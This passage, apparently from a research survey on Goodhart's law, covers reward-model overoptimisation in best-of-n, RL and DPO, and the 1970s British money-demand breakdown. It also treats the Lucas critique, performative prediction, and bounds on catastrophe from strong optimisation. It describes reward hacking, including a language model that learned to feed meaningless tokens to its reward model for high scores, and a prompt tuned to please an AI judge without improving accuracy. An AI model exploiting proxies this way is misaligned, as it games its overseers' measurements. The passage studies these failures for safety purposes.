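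Raising scores to a power this way doesn't change how they rank individual answers, so this is another case where preserving the ranking doesn't prevent Goodhart failure when training maximises an average. However, the comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties because Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight. For the same policy, a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

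In another experiment, training itself produced the heavy tail. The language model learned to send token sequences directly to the reward model, without the prompt, which can earn very high rewards for meaningless text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The set-up is artificial, but it shows that rewards can look light-tailed on ordinary answers and still be heavy-tailed on the answers that optimisation finds.

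### The tail of the scores and the tail of the error

A heavy tail in the scores is different from a heavy tail in the error. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, collected 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts and found that the tail of a single reward model's scores varied from light to heavy across prompts. But they rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, so "heavy" here means that many answers score close to the maximum, rather than that a few scores are extremely large. In several of their tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, accuracy still fell as n, the number of answers sampled, grew towards 1,024, so limiting the scores doesn't prevent the decline under best-of-n.

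Gui and colleagues explain that best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so its success depends on whether the top-ranked answers are good. They tested this on public data with 32 answers per question, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they checked whether the top four answers were correct less often than the average answer.

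This happened in only six combinations, all of them in coding. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at best-of-32. With three other reward models, including the very large Nemotron-340B, best-of-n started out worse than a random choice and was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse at best-of-32.

They then used half of the data to predict where limiting n would help in the other half. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the quality of the top answers scored 0.98. Those based on the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranked correctly did almost as well, at 0.97, so average accuracy was more informative here than the theory might suggest. Predictions based on the spread of the scores in the upper tail reached only 0.36.

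### Domains, ceilings and finite pools

A common objection to the tail theorems is that real errors depend on the domain, as in Garrabrant's extremal type, rather than being random noise added to the target. For example, someone who judges research proposals well may have no defence against a proposal designed to manipulate them. Kwa and colleagues accept that error and target are probably not independent in practice.

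But a change of domain can look much like a heavy tail. Suppose ordinary proxy values are standard normal, and 1 case in 100,000 comes from a domain where the proxy has broken down, with values spread ten times as widely and unrelated to the target. Among cases above 3, only 0.3% come from the broken domain. Above 5 it is 91%, and above 6 more than 99.9%. Neither domain has a heavy tail, but selection goes from helpful to useless as the cutoff rises by two or three points. The objection therefore applies more to the assumption of independence than to the warning. The outcome can also be worse than the theorems predict if target values in the broken domain are below average.

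Another objection is that proxy scores in practice have a maximum. A language model, for example, accepts inputs of limited length, so there are only finitely many inputs to score. Kwa and colleagues reply that a distribution can be heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it up to those values. Designers can also impose a much lower ceiling on the proxy, but this has drawbacks.

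The objection is stronger when it concerns the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues prove that if a proxy fails only in its top 1 in 10,000 cases, the failure can change the result of best-of-32 by at most 0.32% of the target's range. Some heavy tails also take effect slowly. In their simulations, all the heaviest tails made the target fall within 512 draws, but one only slightly heavier than normal did not. A higher correlation between proxy and target made the fall later and smaller but did not prevent it.

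The same mathematics limits what a successful test can show. A pool of 32 answers contains almost no information about the top 1 in 10,000, so two proxies could behave identically in every such test and differ completely under stronger selection. Maier and colleagues use this kind of uncertainty to argue for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI. They say that every trained system departs from its developers' intentions, that such a departure is harmless under strong optimisation only in narrow conditions, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point it becomes harmful. They conclude that, by default, strong optimisation plausibly makes the target fall.

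The evidence from reward models doesn't support that conclusion for mild selection, since 59 of the 65 combinations showed no sign of failure at the top of the ranking. It also shows that developers can sometimes find the point where the proxy starts to fail, if they can check enough answers for correctness. But the evidence covers only questions with verifiable answers and at most 32 candidates. Developers who optimise much harder, or for a target that is hard to check, have no comparable evidence that the proxy will stay reliable.

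## When acting on the proxy changes the relationship

Goodhart's own example was the demand for money in Britain. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England estimated equations for how much money people chose to hold. The amount rose with incomes and prices and fell when other assets paid more interest. If that relationship was stable, the growth of the money stock was a usable proxy for spending and, in time, for inflation. A 1972 paper in the Bank's bulletin described such equations as accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

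In September 1971 the Bank of England put into effect a reform called Competition and Credit Control. Until then, the big high-street banks had all paid the same interest on deposits, 2 percentage points below the Bank's own rate, and the authorities had capped bank lending. The reform ended both arrangements. The banks began to compete for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable deposit receipts that pay a market rate.

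*The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank of England paper by Hacche, fitted equations to data from before the reform and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. M3, a broad measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew faster than forecast in nine of them, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. M1, a narrow measure that leaves out time deposits, stayed much closer to its forecasts. Over the whole period, M1 grew by about 20%, M3 by about 75% and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100%.

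A company that moved its savings into a bank deposit raised M3 without spending any more. At times, market rates on deposits exceeded the rate at which the safest companies could borrow, so those companies borrowed from banks just to deposit the money.

The economists Artis and Lewis argued that the demand for money had not shifted and that people were holding more of it than they wanted. Hacche replied that a surplus should also have appeared in M1, and that companies with too much money would not have kept borrowing. Canada had also ended its banks' interest-rate agreement in 1967, and its money stock then behaved much as Britain's did later.

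In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart recalls that each country tended to target whichever measure of money had shown the most stable link with national income, and that by 1975 these links seemed to have broken down most for the measures chosen as targets. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

Some of this would have happened anyway. The link that looks most stable in past data probably looks that way partly by luck, and the oil shock of 1973–74 disturbed every relationship. In Britain, the government did not publish a target for money growth until 1976, and Hacche notes that the authorities influenced M3 only indirectly, through interest rates. The British link therefore seems to have broken more because the rules for banks changed than because anyone was steering M3 towards a target.

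### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason for such breakdowns. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so an equation that describes their behaviour under one policy may not hold under another.

The standard illustration is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Suppose a government wants to lower unemployment, u, by raising inflation, π, and that the true relationship is

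u = 5 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ)

where πᵉ is the inflation that people expect, and all figures are percentages. If prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed wages, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms sell, and firms hire more.

At first the central bank aims for 2% inflation. Actual inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. Putting 2 in place of πᵉ gives

u = 6 − 0.5π

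An economist who plots the data finds this line. It seems to promise that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%.

The central bank now aims for 6% inflation. In the first year people still expect 2%, and unemployment does fall to 3%. Then they notice and write 6% into their wage agreements. The line becomes u = 8 − 0.5π, and at 6% inflation unemployment is back at 5%. The slope is still −0.5, but the whole line has moved up by 2 percentage points, which cancels the fall in unemployment the government hoped for. If the bank then returns to 2% while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 7%.

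More data from the first period would not have helped. The economist could have written the relationship as

u = 6 − 0.5π + k × (πᵉ − 2)

While everyone expects 2%, the last term is zero for any value of k, so the data provide no information about k. But k determines the effect of a lasting change in policy.

| k | Unemployment at a steady 2% inflation | Unemployment at a steady 6% inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
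| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 (the model above) | 5 | 5 |

In general, the target depends on both the proxy and the policy:

G = f(M, policy)

Data from a single policy show only one slice of f. Every slice here is a straight line, so the problem is different from a bend outside the observed range. A short trial would expose a bend in a fixed curve, but here it could mislead. If expectations close half the gap each year, unemployment under the 6% policy is 3% in the first year, and a government that judged the policy then would call it a success. Unemployment then rises to 4%, 4.5% and 4.75% over the next three years.

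Goodhart considers Lucas's point the core of Goodhart's law but thinks the law is broader, because the authorities change their behaviour too. Once they have announced a target, they want to be seen to hit it and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so.

### Does the function itself change?

Mateusz claims that nobody can change a causal diagram by acting on its variables. If so, a relationship that an intervention seems to break (a non-interference failure) must always have depended on something the diagram left out. In the Phillips example, the missing variable is expected inflation. In the British case, it is largely the interest rate that banks paid on deposits. Before 1971 that rate moved in step with the Bank of England's own rate, and Hacche found no significant effect from it in the earlier data.

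One objection is that this claim can never be wrong. Whatever happens, someone can add a variable called "policy", or even the date, and say the function was always f(M, policy). Such a function doesn't help forecast the effect of a policy that nobody has tried.

The claim can be tested by naming the missing variable and checking whether the larger function holds under both policies. Hacche tried this by adding the rate on certificates of deposit from late 1971 onwards. The equation for M3 improved, but the estimated long-run effect of a 1% rise in income also rose from about 0.5% to about 1%. Either something else was still missing or there were too few data to estimate the effect precisely. The slope in the Phillips example might also depend on policy. If inflation becomes erratic, firms may stop treating higher prices as a reason to hire, and the slope of 0.5 would shrink.

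Adding variables one at a time could go on indefinitely. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, quote the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's solution of modeling people's preferences, technology and information explicitly and working out how they would respond to each new policy. That works if the policy doesn't change the preferences, technology or information themselves.

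Mateusz's point is merely a choice of words if the missing variable stays unnamed. Naming it makes the point useful, because places where that variable has already changed become evidence. The Bank of England, for example, could have looked at Canada's experience before September 1971. If relationships changed whenever governments acted, for no reason that carried over from one country to another, the Bank could have learned nothing from Canada.

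### Predictions that change what they predict

In machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ. The aim is to minimise the average error on D(θ), where θ affects both the predictions and the data.

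When using a model changes the data it predicts, a solution can be stable or optimal. A stable model is the best one for the data its use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data its own use produces.

Their example is a biased coin, but the same numbers can describe loans. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a good record and half a poor one. The model predicts that a share 0.5 + θ of the first group and 0.5 − θ of the second will repay. The actual shares are

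good record: 0.7 + 0.2θ

poor record: 0.3 − 0.2θ

The terms in θ represent the effect of the predictions, which the bank uses to set interest rates. The bank first learns θ = 0.2 from old data that predictions had not affected. Using that model widens the gap between the groups, so retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable model at θ = 0.25. The optimal model has θ = 1/3.

| Model | Predicted repayment (good, poor) | Actual repayment (good, poor) | Average squared error |
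| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 70%, 30% | 74%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's predictions are off by almost 7 points for both groups, yet it has the lowest prediction error. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, which drives them further apart and makes their outcomes closer to certain, and so easier to predict. Average repayment is 50% under all three models. The model is optimal only in prediction error, which is itself a proxy, and applicants with poor records do worse under it than under the other two.

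Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and curved enough, and the data do not change too much in response to the model. Under similar conditions, every stable model is close to an optimal one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal without such conditions. They identify conditions under which a developer can minimise the error directly.

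Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why an optimal model is harder to find than a stable one. To check that a model is stable, a developer needs only the data that this model produces. To check that it is optimal, the developer has to know how every other model would perform on the data it would produce, which requires knowing all of D. Retraining can therefore settle on a model that looks fine on its own data but may not be optimal.

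Perdomo and colleagues, like Mateusz, assume that the rule linking models to data never changes, so the same model must produce the same distribution whenever it is used. The Phillips example breaks this assumption if θ stands only for the inflation aim, since the same 6% policy gives 3% unemployment at first and 5% later. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the response also depends on history.

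They also object to treating the subject as Goodhart's law under a new name, because the relationship can change without anyone manipulating anything. If a navigation system sends thousands of drivers leaving a concert down the fastest road, the road jams, though every driver followed the advice honestly. Sometimes the change is intended. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so they can help them, and if the help works, the predictions turn out wrong.

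### When people can alter the inputs

Hennessy and Goodhart study deliberate manipulation. In their model, a statistician fits a linear formula to unmanipulated records and publishes it. Later applicants can alter their inputs at a cost, and each wants the highest predicted value net of that cost. Altering the inputs does not change the true outcome.

Suppose the formula gives 2 points for each unit of an input x, and changing x by a units takes effort worth 2a² points to the applicant. The applicant's net gain from adding a units is 2a − 2a² points, which is largest at a = ½. Everyone therefore adds half a unit, and every prediction is 1 point too high. The statistician can fix this by subtracting 1 from the formula.

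Now suppose the cost depends on the size of the lie relative to the truth, as it might in a company's accounts, and is 2a²/x. Everyone then inflates x by half. The error is x points, so subtracting a constant no longer corrects it. The statistician has to lower the slope from 2 to about 1.46. At that slope people inflate x by 37%, so the prediction is 1.46 × 1.37x, or about 2x.

The functional form of the cost of manipulation therefore decides whether the line linking proxy to target moves down or changes slope. Records from people who didn't manipulate the proxy contain no information about that cost. In Hennessy and Goodhart's general method, the statistician works out how the people in the old data would have manipulated their inputs in response to each candidate formula, measures each formula's error on the inputs altered in response to it, and chooses the formula with the smallest error.

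The correction makes the predictions accurate again, but applicants still manipulate the proxy. In the first example, each applicant puts half a point into manipulation that the formula has already discounted, because anyone who stopped would receive a prediction 1 point too low. Smaller coefficients reduce this wasted effort, and halving the coefficient from 2 to 1 would also cut the uncorrected error from 1 point to a quarter of a point. But a statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores that effort and shrinks the coefficients less than would be best for everyone together.

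The method also assumes that the cost of manipulation is the same for everyone and that the statistician knows it. If some applicants could manipulate at a quarter of the cost, they would gain 4 points while the others gained 1, and no single adjustment would be right for both groups. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) partly addresses this by estimating a model of manipulation from data, and Hennessy and Goodhart credit it with a real-world experiment.

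### A recommender that shifts tastes

Modelling preferences explicitly is harder when the policy changes the preferences. In the simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang that went wrong because of one number, the user's taste after t recommendations is

(α × original taste + sum of the recommendations) / (α + t)

If α were 50, as the designer assumed, the original taste would still make up a third of the current one after 100 recommendations, but α is 5, so it makes up less than 5%.

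In each round the user says whether the next item should be higher or lower on a scale, and the algorithm moves by a step that shrinks over time. The designer chooses only the size of the first step. Under the model with the wrong α, the best first step appears to be 0.19, but it is actually 0.31. That modest difference eliminated nearly all of the satisfaction, partly because the simulation heavily penalises small errors in tracking the user's shifting taste. An exact match with the current taste is worth 100,000 points, a miss by 0.01 about 9,000, and a miss by 0.1 only 100.

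The score also compares each item with the user's current taste. An algorithm could change that taste a lot and still score very well, so even the "true" target in this simulation doesn't measure whether the change was good for the user.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue more generally that an algorithm should be judged on the data that appear after people start using it, whereas developers usually test it on a fixed dataset. They suspect that such feedback also produces heavy-tailed errors, though they call this idea speculative.

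### Would learning from causes help?

If a model used only inputs that cause the outcome, people who changed those inputs to get a better prediction would also improve the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention families who buy more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success. The extra books would help the child if owning books helped children learn, but if the number of books only reflects how much a family values knowledge, buying more changes the prediction and does little for the child's success.

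Majka and colleagues found three structures in which ignoring causes can misalign a proxy: ordinary confounding, where a hidden factor affects both proxy and goal; a new one they call "mirror confounding"; and a "cascading" structure. Their result is a reason to pay attention to causes, but it doesn't establish that learning from causal inputs weakens Goodhart's law.

The Phillips example suggests a limit to how much using only true causes as proxies could help. Unexpected inflation does lower unemployment in that model, so an economist who followed this rule would still include inflation. The gain still disappears, because the effect of inflation depends on what people expect, and the policy changes their expectations.

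## What the curves look like in machine learning

AI researchers can optimise the same proxy at many strengths and measure the target each time, whereas a central bank cannot rerun a decade under a different policy. Their main difficulty is measuring the target, because finding out what people want from a chatbot takes many expensive human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a "gold" reward model in place of people.

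The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled the better answer in each of many pairs. The researchers trained the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

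The rise and fall of the gold score appeared with both methods, while the proxy score kept rising. If K is the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

best-of-n: α√K − βK

reinforcement learning: √K · (α − β log √K)

The coefficient α governs the early gain and β the later loss. To find the best-of-n peak, treat √K as the variable. The slope is then α − 2β√K, which reaches zero at √K = α/(2β), so

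K at the peak = α²/(4β²)

gain at the peak = α²/(4β)

The gain returns to zero at four times the peak's K. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The peak is then at 6.25 nats, which is about the best of 1,400 answers, and the gain there is 1.25. Losing all of it would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers. With coefficients like these, someone who overshoots with best-of-n gets less than they could have had, but hardly ever less than they started with. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of √K where the maximum occurs.)

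The best-of-n formula has the same two terms as the approximation behind PACE. That approximation applies only to about the first tenth of a nat, but the formula worked over a far longer range. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 draws, or 10 nats.

### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at K = e^(2(α/β − 1)), so its position is very sensitive to β. If α is 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7 to 20 nats and raises the gain there from 1.4 to 1.8. In the experiments, α was nearly the same across proxy model sizes, while β fell as the proxies got larger. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and β again fell.

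More training data also raised the gold score and reduced its later decline, though the coefficients didn't follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped more than training on the same ones four times, which made no difference.

The size of the language model mattered less. One with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same K. This suggests that the reward model determines where the peak is, although two sizes are not much evidence.

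Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so equal KL does not mean equal pressure on the proxy. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

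They interpret β as mostly reflecting extremal failure, which they blame for the fall in the target score. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to √K, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional failure. β fell as reward models got larger, which fits this interpretation, but the experiments did not test it separately. Any curve that rises less steeply than its proxy and then bends down could be split the same way.

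### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on human preferences. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. The target was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

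The same hump appeared with all three methods. Under loose constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of a pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in K. But a quadratic in √K, which has the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did. A good fit to either formula is therefore weak evidence about the process that produced the curve.

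Rafailov and colleagues suggest a cause that is specific to these methods. The training objective compares only the answers in the data, which leaves the probability of every other answer largely unconstrained. Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, and starts with equal probabilities. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. DPO's objective gives the same score to a model that puts 50% on each of A and B as to one that puts 1% on each of them and 98% on C. In a small simulation with a single preference, all three methods moved probability to sequences that were not in the data.

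This shows that the mechanism can operate, but not that it caused the decline in the summaries. Length is another possible cause, because DPO tends to make answers longer. Correcting for length changed the curve, but the hump remained.

### How much optimisation the data can support

If a reward model learns from limited data, at some point further optimisation should have nothing left to work with. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows like

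√min(log M, K)

where M, in this formula only, is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget.

They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant. The optimiser sees M comparisons and then picks a relevant answer. They prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

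The limit from K applies no matter how good the data are. If the starting policy ignores the rewards, a budget of K allows a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M limits the achievable reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is only average. At best, the optimiser picks the highest of about 2pM answers, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

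They also show that an optimiser can get close to this limit. It ranks √(2M) answers by comparing every pair, which takes about M comparisons. If K is large enough, choosing the best relevant answer then gives a gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). For large M, this is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2.

The table applies the upper limit with σ = 1 and p = 0.01. The useful budget is the K at which the two limits are equal.

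| Comparisons | Useful budget (nats) | Equivalent best-of-n | Largest possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 56 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 5,400 | 3.9 |
| 10 million | 12.2 | 540,000 | 4.9 |

The implied rule is to let K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's mistakes. In practice, the rule is a better guide to how the budget should grow than to how large it should be, because developers don't know p. For a hundredfold increase in data, the upper limit supports about 4.6 more nats, but the construction that compares every pair supports only 2.3.

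### A plateau or a decline?

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and applied best-of-n with n up to that number (about 8 nats). They also tried exponential reweighting. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any optimisation strength and fitted a curve to these peaks. The table gives the share of variation that each formula explained for best-of-n.

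| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

In the noisy data, random variation had changed about a third of the labels. The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not distinguish the two, which is unsurprising because they are almost linearly related over this range. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the tests favoured √log M.

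These fits test only the part of the formula that depends on data. They also can't show whether the gold score falls after its peak, because every curve has a highest point, even one that flattens or is still rising when the test ends.

The theory predicts a plateau. In the proof that the limit is nearly attainable, the proxy for each answer is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Raising the average of that proxy raises the average target by the same amount, so more optimisation cannot do harm. A decline therefore requires a proxy that misestimates the expected gold reward from the comparisons, as the reward models in the 2022 experiments apparently did.

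### Shapes other than a hump

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible curves for methods that select among a model's answers without retraining it. They rank answers by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The rank u of the answer that best-of-n picks then has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. According to their theorem, the average gold score rises, falls, rises then falls, or falls then rises, depending on how gold scores change at the two ends of the ranking.

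| Curve as selection gets stricter | Gold score at the lowest proxy ranks | Gold score at the highest proxy ranks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improves throughout | Rising or flat | Rising or flat |
| Improves, then declines | Rising | Falling |
| Declines, then improves | Falling | Rising |
| Declines throughout | Falling or flat | Falling or flat |

The theorem is meant to cover any bounded gold score, which is too general. Suppose an answer has a gold score of 1 if its proxy rank is between 50% and 90% or in the top 1%, and 0 otherwise.

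| n | 1 | 3 | 25 | 100 | 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gold score | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

This curve changes direction twice, but a developer who stopped testing at n = 25 would see only a single rise and fall. For best-of-n, the claim holds if the gold score changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises.

The slope at the lowest ranks is also a poor predictor of selection's initial effect, because a single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. For example, if the gold score rises only over the lowest tenth of ranks and then falls at the same rate, the higher-ranked of two random answers has a lower gold score on average than a single random answer, even though the conditions predict an initial gain.

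Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top answers. Even when it was wrong for just the top 5%, a softer form of selection with a well-chosen setting gave about 10% more gold reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. At that n, best-of-n picks an answer from the top 5% more than nine times out of ten. They also trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences. When the gold score rose and then fell, they could find the peak by calibrating n against gold scores. The best choice was not to select at all when the proxy was at odds with the gold score throughout.

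The target may also barely move as the proxy improves. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised the pass rate of a system's explanations from 23% to 80% by adopting the vocabulary an AI judge preferred. The system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

### When the optimiser runs into a limit

In reinforcement learning, the target can decline even if it and the proxy are both simple sums. Suppose a robot spends a share x of its time cleaning and a share y on repairs, and is idle for the rest. The target is x + 2y and the proxy is 2x + y. The robot starts with 10% of its time on each task and always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

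| Stage | Cleaning | Repairs | Proxy | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No idle time left | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

While the robot has idle time, it does more of both tasks and the target rises. Once the idle time runs out, it can raise the proxy only by swapping repairs for cleaning, and each swap lowers the target.

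*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens more generally. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a shape with flat faces. If the angle between proxy and target is less than 90°, optimisation from a point inside the shape raises both at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the target. The path turns again at each new face, and after each turn the proxy rises more slowly for the same amount of movement.

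One study tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with randomly generated rewards and proxies at various angles to them. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the target ended below its highest value. In the rest, fully optimising the proxy gave the highest target value of any optimisation strength tested. These shares depend on the mix of worlds and proxies in the test, so they are not an estimate for real systems.

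The geometry also provides a rule for stopping early. Let θ be the largest angle that could separate the target from the proxy, and φ the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is moving. The target could then be as much as φ + θ away from that direction. It is sure not to fall as long as this sum is at most 90°, which is the same as

cos φ ≥ sin θ

The left side is the proxy's current rate of increase divided by its greatest possible rate, so the optimiser can measure it. In the robot example, θ is 37° and sin θ is 0.6. The left side starts at 1 and drops to 0.32, below sin θ, when the idle time runs out, so the robot stops there, at the target's peak.

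In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is large because the rule guards against the worst target within the angle. If the robot's designers had wanted exactly what the proxy measured, they would have lost 18% by stopping at the same point. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on θ. If the real angle exceeds this limit, the target may fall as much as it would have without the rule.

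### When the reachable outcomes are worse than the start

The robot's target fell from its peak but stayed well above its starting value. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when strong optimisation would leave the target far below its starting value. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy that depends only on outcomes.

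They compare two failures. A humanoid robot that moves at random falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world into something people would hate. If the second result is much worse than the first, they set a threshold between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic.

To keep the expected target at a threshold v or above, they prove that the proxy must contain at least

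(1/a) · KL(v ‖ w)

bits of information about what people want. Here w is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and KL(v ‖ w) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w. The factor a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest. If each outcome is achievable only one time in a million, the proxy has to identify something like a million safe outcomes so that the agent can find one it can reach.

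With v = 0.5 and w = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits, and the proxy's minimum size depends almost entirely on a. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to meet. If a is one in a trillion, it needs at least 500 gigabytes.

The theorem assumes that people's opinion of one outcome gives no information about their opinion of any other. An extension lets groups of outcomes share the same value, and *a* becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that *a* would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. But if a group were as broad as "nobody gets hurt", a capable agent could almost always reach it, and the minimum would drop to a few bits. The likelihood of catastrophe therefore depends largely on how far human preferences generalise.

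They also prove that mild optimisation can help even when the proxy contains very little information. However tight the limit on that information, optimising some proxy at some level of pressure does better than acting without information. The proof establishes only that such a proxy exists, and it doesn't give the level of pressure at which performance peaks.

Aouad and colleagues describe their model as close to this one, but theirs has a plateau rather than a catastrophe. This is because an answer that no comparison covers in their model is on average as good as the starting policy's answers, whereas an outcome that the proxy misjudges here is on average far worse than the start.

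### What a gold model cannot show about people

A gold reward model makes these experiments affordable, but it measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, which may itself depart from people's judgements.

| Best of | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

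Most people would say the sponge is right, but the gold model scored the pothole higher, so by its measure, going from 10 answers to 30,000 was an improvement.

If the proxy and the gold model share a flaw, such as overrating long answers, the gold score can keep rising while people like the answers less. The real target could therefore peak before the gold score does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second gap, which includes cases where human raters choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. A GPT-4 judge has the same weakness. Strong optimisation may also produce answers unlike any in the gold model's training data, so its scores could be least reliable at the end of the curve, where researchers most need them.

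### A hump does not identify its cause

The second job in the hiring example follows the best-of-n formula exactly under exponential reweighting, with α = 0.85 and β = 0.4. The curve peaks, at 1.125 nats, because people with very high scores get bored.

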